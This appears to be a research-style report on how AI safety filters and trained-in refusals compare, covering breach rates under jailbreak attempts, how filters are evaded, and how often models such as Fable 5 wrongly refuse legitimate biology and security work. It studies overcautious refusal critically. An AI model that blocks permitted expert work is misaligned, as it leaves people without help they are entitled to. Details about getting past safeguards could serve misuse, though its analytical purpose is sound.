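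| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The new design adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, down from roughly 25% for the older one.

The other two improvements are less certain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 filter's 0.38%, but the researchers' rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The new system's breach rate is based on a single serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. The older design's rate would have produced three or four in that many attempts, so the new system is probably stronger, but luck could explain some of the gap. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

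The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The researchers give no figure for this, though it would matter more to a virologist than any figure in the table. The second classifier may correct many of the probe's mistakes, since the probe alone doesn't decide whether to block a request.

### Filters that anyone can run beside an open model

People who run an open-weight model themselves can't use Anthropic's filter, but they can choose among several free ones. The most adjustable is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It reads the deployer's written policy along with each message, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a label. It has no fixed list of forbidden topics.

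Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* prints a filter's policy in full. The policy instructs the filter to label a message unsafe if it requests or harmfully depicts any of nine kinds of content, including a category for malware, hacking and unauthorised access. The filter should label a "benign mention" safe, meaning a sensitive topic raised for purposes such as education, prevention or defence. Six short examples follow, including a question about protecting children from online predators, which is labelled safe.

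A filter might treat an incident responder's log as a harmful depiction because it describes hacking throughout, or as a benign mention because its purpose is defence. A security company could resolve this by adding a sentence to the filter's definitions that classes logs and malware samples submitted for analysis as safe. The change would take effect with the next request, without any retraining.

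The rules DeepSeek wrote for its own hosted service forbid advice on cybercrime, including hacking and data tampering. They make no exception for defenders, so experts with legitimate questions can be refused too. *DeepSeek-R1* reprints the rules and encourages other developers to adapt them.

A filter may still apply a well-written policy badly. On OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard was right only 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) also found a gap in performance when filters had to follow custom policies, and suggests extra training data to narrow it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.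 Few hospitals have that many, so a written policy may be their best option.

Deployers have less to write with Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team, but more options to choose from. It comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and supports 119 languages and dialects. It labels text safe, unsafe or controversial. To create the third label, the team trained one set of models to be strict and another to be lenient, then marked text as controversial where the two sets disagreed. Deployers can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A separate version checks an answer token by token as the main model generates it.

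The choice of mode has a large effect on the filter's score. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On one set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The better mode changed because the people who labelled the two sets used different standards for what counts as harmful.

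This also weakens the report's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts, because the team counted whichever mode did better on each test, while a deployer has to pick one. In either mode, the average over those seven tests is about 86, almost the same as WildGuard's 85.8. WildGuard is an older open filter from the Allen Institute for AI.

Llama Guard 4 is Meta's current filter in this family. It has 12 billion parameters and handles both text and images (*AprielGuard*, 2025). On text, it doesn't seem to improve on its predecessor. In *RealGuard*'s (2026) comparison, Llama Guard 3 and 4 each caught about 63% of harmful requests and just over half of harmful answers.

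In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the Llama filters passed 97% to 99% of benign prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones, many of which were attempts to get past a safeguard. Qwen3Guard-8B passed 91.2% of benign prompts and caught 82.0% of harmful ones. A deployer who chose Llama Guard for its low false positive rate would get very little protection, at least against prompts like those tested.

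### The same requests with and without a filter

DeepSeek has published the most useful comparison for open-weight models, because it tested its model both as downloaded and on its own service, which adds a separate filter. The filter first checks each request against a list of risky keywords. If any match, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the conversation alongside written rules and decides whether to withdraw the answer.

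The company's researchers wrote 560 risky questions in Chinese and translated them into English. GPT-4o then judged every answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection. A safe answer had to be relevant and point out the ethical risk. The researchers repeated the test with prompts designed to get past safeguards. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these results, in percent:

| System | Unsafe, plain questions | Rejected, plain questions | Unsafe, under attack | Rejected, under attack |
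|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |

Under attack, the filter protected far better than R1's own safety training, which almost stopped working. The filter reduced unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, and no other company's model in the table came close to that rate.

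The filter looks worse on plain questions, where rejections rose by 21.7 points but unsafe answers fell by only 16.7. The other 5 points must have come from answers that GPT-4o would have rated safe, so nearly a quarter of the extra rejections were probably unnecessary. The difference was also 5 points for V3, and about 8 points for R1's answers about illegal activity, a category that includes drugs and cybercrime.

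Qwen2.5, an open-weight model that DeepSeek presumably ran without a filter, gave somewhat more unsafe answers than the filtered R1 but rejected only a fifth as many questions. About 81% of its answers were safe and informative, compared with 64% for the filtered R1. So a well-trained model without a filter can do better than a mediocre model with one, as long as nobody is trying to break its safety training.

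These figures can't be used to estimate a false positive rate for experts, since every question was deliberately risky. DeepSeek's other safety scores are also less informative than they look. R1's score on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, rose from 35.0 to 89.3 with the filter, but the researchers attribute the low score without it to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. In a test across 50 languages, a rejection earned four points out of five, so a system could score 80% by refusing everything.

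Anthropic's comparison also found that filters reduced deliberate misuse more than safety training did. The researchers tested different set-ups on a random sample of prompts from the attacks on their first filter. With no safety training, the model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer about 16% of the time. Safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding a filter on requests lowered it to 2%, and filtering answers as well lowered it to 0.5%.

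This filter refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so the comparison was hardly fair to trained-in refusals. However, an improved version that refused about 1.74% of traffic did even better on the same prompts. Nobody had attacked that version directly, so its result is probably a little too favorable.

A weaker filter may stop fewer harmful prompts than the model behind it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put WildGuard in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 disguised harmful prompts through each of four combinations of model and disguise. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of each 100. The models then refused another 34 to 44, or roughly half to three fifths of the prompts that reached them. The filter still cut the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points compared with no filter, although one of the four reductions could have been due to chance.

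The method is worth copying. A blocked request gets a fixed message and never reaches the model, so testers can count the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately with no extra work. Most studies publish only the combined total and credit all of it to the filter. The filter also blocked nothing when the harmful content was in a form it couldn't read, so a deployer should check that a filter covers every kind of input the product accepts.

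The closest comparison of how separate filters and trained-in refusals affect legitimate users is in an appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers*. The researchers picked 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection of real chats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself refused 3.6% of them, and the filter blocked a further 3.4%, so adding the filter nearly doubled the refusals. The comparison is imperfect because the filter covered only chemical weapons, while the model's training covered every kind of harm. The researchers also didn't check each conversation for harmful intent, so some of the refusals may have been right.

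In general, if a filter blocks a share f of legitimate requests and the model refuses a share m of those that get through, the combined refusal rate is

r = f + (1 − f)m

Adding a filter can lower the overall refusal rate for legitimate requests (r) only if the developer also relaxes the model's refusal training. If the model alone refuses 10% of these requests (m = 10%), adding a filter that independently blocks 5% raises r to 14.5%. If the developer also retrains the model so that m falls to 2%, r drops to 6.9%. Companies that add filters to already cautious models without relaxing the training therefore increase refusals for expert users.

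### How an average hides the cost to experts

A filter can have a very low false positive rate across all traffic and still block much of one profession's legitimate work. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.38% of all requests, security work makes up 1% of requests, and every error falls on security work. Out of 100,000 requests, 1,000 concern security, and the filter wrongly blocks 380 of them, or 38%.

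The general rule is

rate in the field = overall rate × share of errors in the field ÷ field's share of traffic

The next table applies it to the refusal rates of Anthropic's two filters, keeping security at 1% of traffic and treating every block as a mistake:

| Share of errors that fall on security work | Overall rate 0.38% | Overall rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (errors spread evenly) | 0.38% | 0.05% |
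| 50% | 19% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 38% | 5% |

Even the 5% block rate in the last cell could disrupt an investigation. If blocks were independent, a responder who sent twenty requests would have about a 64% chance of being blocked at least once.

The first column uses the rate from a filter for chemical weapons, which would have little reason to block security work. The example shows what an average can hide and doesn't estimate what responders face. But there is good evidence that errors cluster. The 2025 filter blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, the graduate-level test, though all of them are ordinary exam questions. The chemistry conversations had a block rate of 3.4%, about nine times the rate for general traffic.

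WildGuard's errors are even more uneven. Figures from Zhang, Guan and colleagues imply that it blocked about 13 of 100 ordinary benign prompts and 78 of 100 benign prompts chosen because they look dangerous, while Llama Guard 3 blocked about 1 and 10, respectively. The researchers warn against relying on the exact rates, which come from small samples.

Trained-in refusals cluster in the same way, as the competition requests and the protein-design prompts showed. But a company can miss the problem more easily with a hosted filter, because operators normally tune these filters against general traffic, where experts are a tiny minority. The main experiments on the 2026 successor, for example, used thresholds at which the filter flagged 0.1% of a general collection of chats. A threshold chosen this way puts almost no limit on how often the filter flags a chemist's requests. Publishing a separate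 flag rate for each profession would be more useful than lowering the average again.

### Cost, correction and fit

Unlike a trained-in refusal, a separate filter adds processing to every request, which is why Artificial Analysis calls it a tax. The filter can often check the request while the main model runs, without slowing it. If the filter checks the answer, the system may have to hold text back until the check is done.

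The most flexible filters also need the most computing power. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can take a lot of time and computing power, and in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where speed matters less than accurate labels with an explanation. Maginative reports that OpenAI spent up to 16% of total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning in some launches. A small clinic with one machine would do better with the smallest Qwen3Guard, which scored only two points below the largest on English prompts.

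Filters are faster to correct than trained-in refusals. If a filter that uses a written policy blocks malware analysts, the company can rewrite the policy, which Maginative says takes hours instead of weeks. A trained classifier takes longer because the company has to retrain it, as Anthropic did with its biology filter. Neither fix changes the main model, so its other abilities aren't at risk.

Correcting trained-in refusals means another round of safety tuning, which risks reducing the model's capabilities. Waiting for the next release may not help either. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the balance between refusing and complying stayed stable across generations and sizes within a family of open-weight models. A hospital that finds one model too cautious might do better with a different developer's model.

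A filter with a written policy is also easier to inspect. An outsider can read DeepSeek's eleven rules and see that they make no exception for defenders, and gpt-oss-safeguard shows its reasoning for each label. A model's weights contain no such document. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open-weight models in 4,200 interactions across seven areas of ethics. Mistral Nemo 12B supplied surveillance designs every time but helped with trafficking in only 26.7% of cases. A deployer could find this pattern only by running the tests.

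Filters have this advantage only if their operators publish the rules. Anthropic left some details of its method out of the 2025 paper to protect the system's security. This is a reasonable precaution, but a blocked customer of a hosted service may therefore know less about the filter than the owner of an open-weight model can learn about its refusals by testing the model.

Filters are also better suited to users who need different settings. A hospital can apply one filter policy to the page its patients use and another to its toxicologists' tool, with the same model behind both. Artificial Analysis advises choosing restrictive filters for clinical tools because one missed harmful prompt can be unacceptable. This makes sense for patients, but a toxicologist treating a poisoned patient may find one wrongful block just as unacceptable.

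Trained-in behaviour keeps its advantage with partial answers, since a filter can't leave out one dangerous step and let the rest through.

Every design involves a trade-off between the two kinds of error. Artificial Analysis compared open filters on 7,232 prompts and concluded that no single filter suits every product. It worked with Nvidia, which makes some of the filters tested. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) found that stronger security often made commercial filters less usable. They work for Enkrypt AI, which also sells a filter.

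### The case against relying on filters

A filter has to use less compute than the model it guards, so it is usually less capable, which probably explains the high error rate on graduate-level chemistry. Anthropic's researchers found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on both MMLU and GPQA questions while stopping the same share of attacks. The problem should therefore shrink as filters improve, although the guarded models also improve and experts will ask them harder questions.

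Zhang, Guan and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Li and Zhan that a filter checking only the request has to treat as harmful any request it can't resolve. If so, such filters over-refuse because they don't check the answer. Checking both should help, because a worrying question about a toxin might lead to an answer about first aid, and a filter needs both to detect that.

The main model is not always better than a separate filter at telling harmful content from benign. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared how general-purpose models and dedicated filters labeled the same items. The general models flagged 32.9% of benign items on average, and all four filters flagged fewer. But two of the filters also missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

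Safety tuning can make a model worse at detecting harmful content. Anthropic's researchers built versions of their classifier from a raw model and a safety-tuned one, and the raw model gave better results. They suspect the tuned model had already learned too broad an idea of harm, such as treating any discussion of explosives as dangerous, when the task was to identify content about chemical weapons.

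Separate filters also face a theoretical objection. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no efficient external filter can work for every possible model. Their main theorem concerns filters that check requests and run significantly faster than the model. For any ordinary source of harmless requests, there could be a model, and a source of harmful requests for it, such that no filter of this kind can tell the two sources apart. The filter must then let the harmful requests through or block the harmless ones too.

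The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some problems take a fixed amount of computation however clever the solver is. A model that does the computation can therefore find something in a request that a faster filter would miss. A second result is that, in some settings, a filter that checks answers would fail even if it had more computing power than the model, because the harm in an answer can be too hard to recognise.

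Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have later turned into real attacks. Their theorem shows that a perfect filter for every model is impossible. It does not estimate how often a good filter fails on a real model, and the tests of Anthropic's filters are much better evidence about that.

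Ball and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their theorem: a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so safety has to come partly from inside the model. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular refusal training works. DeepSeek-R1 had safety training and still gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time under attack.

The result also applies only to filters that have no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe reads the model's activations, so the result doesn't cover it, although that alone doesn't prove the probe is reliable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier research in which a probe backed by a larger classifier performed nearly as well as the classifier alone, while using little more compute than the probe. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its activations. A hospital or security firm could therefore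 train a probe on its own staff's requests and get a filter that fits their work, but people who download the same model to do harm would leave the filter out.

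## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the same weights with and without filters

DeepSeek tested its filter on deliberately risky questions, but the best evidence on how much a filter hinders ordinary and professional work comes from two hosted models that Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 runs behind filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Mythos 5 has some of those filters switched off. Both share any trained-in refusals, so a difference in their results on the same task should come from the filters alone.

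### What happens to a flagged request

At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* also lists a narrow range of AI development work, such as designing chips for machine learning. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5's filter uses the two-stage design from *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

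Anthropic lifted only the cybersecurity filters for the security teams with access to Mythos 5. For biologists, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity filters on.

The fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers using the Fable 5 API get a refusal unless they have turned it on. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains in the documentation for its testing tool that only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback, so Opus 4.8 doesn't receive requests that Fable 5 itself refuses. Testers can therefore separate the filter's refusals from the model's, as Wintermute and colleagues did for GPT-5.5.

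Anthropic first planned to switch some users to a weaker model without telling them. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, the plan angered researchers, and the company dropped it and promised to alert users. A silent switch would be worse for an expert than an open refusal, because the expert would mistake the weaker model's answer for the stronger one's. Even visible switches caused trouble for testers, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

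The filters stopped misuse in the tests Anthropic describes. With the fallback off, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. It complied with none of one outside partner's single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, including those that used 30 publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

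### How often Fable 5 hands over

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Independent testers found much higher rates because they measured different things.

Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5 through the ten tests in its Intelligence Index and recorded a fallback on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a high rate of refusals "especially on bio and cyber-related questions", and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI measured a rate of nearly 100% on those subjects. BestHub reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results that BestHub credits to a UC Berkeley laboratory, and all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a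 coding benchmark.

| Measure | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All user sessions (Anthropic) | under 5% |
| Tasks in the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis) | about 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (Artificial Analysis) | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% |
| GPQA Diamond (Vals AI) | about 40% (estimated below) |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench | 100% |

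These figures are compatible, because errors concentrated in a few fields have little effect on an average over all traffic. If biology and cybersecurity made up 4% of sessions, a filter could block every one of them and still block fewer than 5% of all sessions.

Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 sent routine incident-response, detection and forensic tasks to Opus 4.8 during initial testing. CSO suggests that the classifiers may be recognising cybersecurity as a subject without trying to tell attack from defence. One expert's first impressions can't establish this, but the near-total refusal rate at Vals AI is consistent with it.

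On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. If Opus 4.8 had taken over on 35% of tasks, the combined pass rate would be 21.0%. The evaluators report 22.0%, which is consistent with a share closer to 15%. They may have counted refusals and completed handovers differently. Either way, the filter made a modest difference to Fable 5's standing against GPT-5.5, which it trailed by 1 point on the tasks it handled alone and by 2 points overall.

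### What the GPQA scores imply

In Vals AI's tests, which used Opus 4.8 as the fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of the graduate-level science questions described earlier. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* also gives a score of 55.56%, which counts every refusal as a failure. That scoring method moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

The usefulness formula turns these two scores into an estimate of how many questions the filter flagged. With refusals counted as failures,

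(1 − r)a = 0.5556

and with the fallback,

(1 − r)a + rb = 0.9318

Subtracting the first line from the second gives rb = 0.3762, so Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to about 37.6% of all the questions. The filter must have flagged at least that many. It can't have flagged more than 44.4%, because then Fable 5 would have needed accuracy above 100% on the rest.

| Share flagged (r) | Fable 5's accuracy on the rest (a) | Opus 4.8's accuracy on flagged questions (b) |
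|---|---|---|
| 37.6% | 89.1% | 100% |
| 40.4% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| 44.4% | 100% | 84.7% |

The middle row assumes that Fable 5 did as well on the questions it answered as the combined system did on the whole test. This is the most natural guess, and it puts the share at roughly 40%. All three rows are estimates that depend on both scores coming from the same set of answers.

How much the filter lowers accuracy on these questions depends heavily on whether the fallback is on. A student using Anthropic's app gets a right answer about 93% of the time, while a developer who hasn't turned on the fallback gets one 56% of the time. The fallback works well here because Opus 4.8 is already very good at exam questions. Vals AI's overall index, which covers a broad range of economically useful tasks, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures.

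Fallback models usually handle exam questions better than expert work. In September, Vals AI repeated its tests on the next version, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of rerouted tasks, so the formula doesn't need an estimate. On SRE Bench, a technical test of 262 tasks, a fallback model helped with 195, or 74%. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks) with that help and 10.69% (28 tasks) without it. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it kept, or 42%, while the system solved 32 of the 195 it rerouted, or 16%.

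Part of that gap may exist because the flagged tasks were harder. If they were no harder than the others, Fable 5.1 without its filter would have solved about 110 tasks instead of 60. The true loss is probably somewhere between zero and 50 tasks, which shows how much b can matter. The value of b was about 0.93 on GPQA and 0.16 on SRE Bench.

### Direct comparisons with Mythos

Comparing Fable and Mythos on the same tasks would remove the need for these estimates. Outsiders couldn't do this in June because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 publicly. The useful pairs of scores come from Anthropic's own tests of later versions.

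Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so filters with a fallback removed a little over half of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5. Opus 4.8 finished the flagged cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 finished the flagged biology tasks. The 5-point drop therefore comes from using a weaker model on flagged tasks, and it would have been larger without a fallback.

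The five-point loss is only an average on that one test. Two of the computer-use scores in the same announcement are even less useful for judging ability, because Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever a filter intervened.

### Why the biology filter began so broad

For its earlier models, Anthropic had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it blocked much more with Fable 5 because it was concerned that well-funded attackers would seek help with highly risky research, which can look quite unlike a request for a weapon, and because the model had become good at practical laboratory science.

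Anthropic's example involves adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into a patient's cells. In one test, models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The changes came from unpublished work by Dyno Therapeutics, so the models could not have memorised the results. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. A gene therapist would want this help, but Anthropic worries that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

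Anthropic acknowledges that the test covers only the simplest trait of a simple virus, and predicting shell assembly is a long way from making a weapon. The test is reasonable evidence that the model can do dual-use work, but it is rather weak evidence of catastrophic risk. In its later account of the filter, Anthropic also reports that its own capability assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help unavailable elsewhere.

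That account also explains why a precise filter is hard to write. Developing the blood-pressure drug captopril involved isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against. A rule against producing dangerous biological material would block both, but an exception for anything with a medical purpose would let through an attacker who claims one.

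Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives, because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Programmers and lawyers got Fable 5 earlier as a result, but it was much less useful to biologists. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic scientist quoted by pharmaphorum, overstated the block when he wrote, "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you," since Opus 4.8 still answered many of these requests.

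### The August revision

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology rules and retraining the classifier, with help from experts inside and outside the company. On 7 August, about two months after the launch, it announced that the retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help healthcare professionals with more of their clinical work.

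If that figure holds for real traffic, and the new classifier doesn't miss more of the dangerous requests than the old one, then at least 85% of the original filter's biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to allow two months later. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

However, the company has described the 85% drop in two ways. In August, it said the drop applied to all biology-related fallbacks. In its September announcement of Fable 5.1, it said the drop applied to fallbacks on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second claim is narrower, so a clinician could reasonably expect less improvement based on it.

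A virologist could expect almost no benefit from the 85% cut, because Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The cut could still reach 85% because most people who ask about biology are presumably patients, students and clinicians, and Anthropic first removed the false positives that affected them.

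LatchBio, one of the two companies behind *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested how much professional work remained blocked. It ran 10,552 trials of biological tasks on Fable 5.1 the day the model was released in September. Fable 5.1 answered seven of the 100 tasks in one therapeutics set. It refused all the long tasks and nearly everything in the biosecurity tests.

Some of the refused questions posed an obvious danger, such as how viruses escape immunity or adapt to new hosts. Fable 5.1 also often refused tasks with no obvious danger, such as interpreting extra or missing copies of genes in human disease, or assessing how a patient's genetic variants affect the response to a drug. It never refused tasks on laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and it seldom refused to write analysis code. A cancer geneticist could therefore have been refused while a zebrafish researcher using the same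 statistical method was not.

Late refusals waste work, which r does not measure. Most refusals in the biosecurity tests came almost at once, but most in the other tests came after Fable 5.1 had started work, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. Two in five of these late refusals involved opening a file in a format that biologists use for single-cell data, so the classifier may have reacted to the file's contents, as it might to an incident responder's log.

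Refusal rates also depended on the software around the model. On one test, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when LatchBio ran it through a program called Pi and 16.8% through Claude Code, with the same tasks and weights. An organisation that measures a filter's false positives in one program may therefore badly misjudge how often its staff will be refused in another.

The fallback model also improved. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, so switching biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 raised b without changing the filter. A patient whose question about a blood test is wrongly flagged now loses little, but a drug designer may still lose a lot because Opus 5 is weaker in biology and has its own filters.

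### Cybersecurity became stricter before it became looser

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

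By Anthropic's own account, those extra false positives brought little benefit. The company found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 (a successor to the open-weight Kimi K2.6), could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic defends such blocks as part of its safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only harmless material. That makes sense as engineering, but the requests blocked within that margin often come from defenders.

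Anthropic loosened the filter on 1 September, when it replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. The announcement says that the new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", and later specifies that people using Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to a policy change, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code and Fable 5 was not. Some of the drop also comes from classifying the same work more accurately, but the announcement doesn't say how much each change contributed.

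The comparison is with Fable 5's previous safeguards, which Anthropic had tightened in July, so part of the improvement might only have reversed that change. That can't explain all of it, because Anthropic says in the system card for Fable 5.1 that false positives are also below their level at Fable 5's launch. Independent figures also show a drop. BestHub reports that the filters intercepted 20.9% of cases for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Vals AI counted 23 of 267 for Fable 5.1, or 8.6%, which is nearly 60% lower, although the two set-ups may have differed. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tried Fable 5.1 on a set of web-programming tasks and remarked that "it does security work now".

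Security professionals still run into the filter. Fable 5.1 sends requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities to an Opus model. Anthropic's help page warns users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, although Fable can assist with routine tasks. The system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", so Anthropic's percentages don't count blocking a penetration tester with a signed contract as a false positive. This report does, because it counts every blocked legitimate request.

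Anthropic charges for some biology requests that it blocks before answering, partly because biology is among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, so the cybersecurity filter was probably still less accurate than the biology filter, at least by the company's own definition.

### Fable 5.2

The arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos for organisations that pass a check.

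Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing. When Anthropic used this test in September, it gave a standard error of roughly 4 points for each model, so a gap of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. For scientists whose work resembles that test, the filter with its fallback now barely reduces performance.

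For dangerous specialities, the same page lists scores for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2. It does include Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off:

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| Designing protein binders from scratch | 85.1% | 82.6% |

The weaker model, Opus 5.5, scores 8 or 9 points lower in cybersecurity but only 2.5 points lower in protein design. A biologist blocked on Fable would lose little if they could use Opus 5.5 without filters. But ordinary users get Opus with its own filters, so for a protein designer, being refused a second time probably matters more than using a weaker model.

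### If the weights were public

Anyone who downloaded Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5, restricted only by its trained-in refusals. Comparing the two versions doesn't show how well those refusals would withstand attempts to get around them, or how much they hinder legitimate users, because both versions have them.

The August revision supports the earlier point that a company can correct a filter in weeks without changing the main model. The September change is weaker evidence because it came with a new version of the model. But Anthropic had resources that few deployers of an open-weight model could match. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch and brought in outside specialists for the biology rules.

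Anthropic also had a lot of customer data, because it required customers to let it keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. But the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have handed over its private questions, and a hospital or an incident responder could have stronger reasons to object. Anthropic has since begun to offer eligible business customers ways to avoid the requirement.

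A hospital that runs an open-weight model with its own filter sees only its own staff's requests, so it would have fewer examples of mistakes to learn from. But it knows who its users are, so it doesn't need to block almost all biology on the first day, as Anthropic did. Its toxicologists can also report a wrongful block to a colleague on site who can change the rule.

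## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: defenders blocked by hosted safeguards

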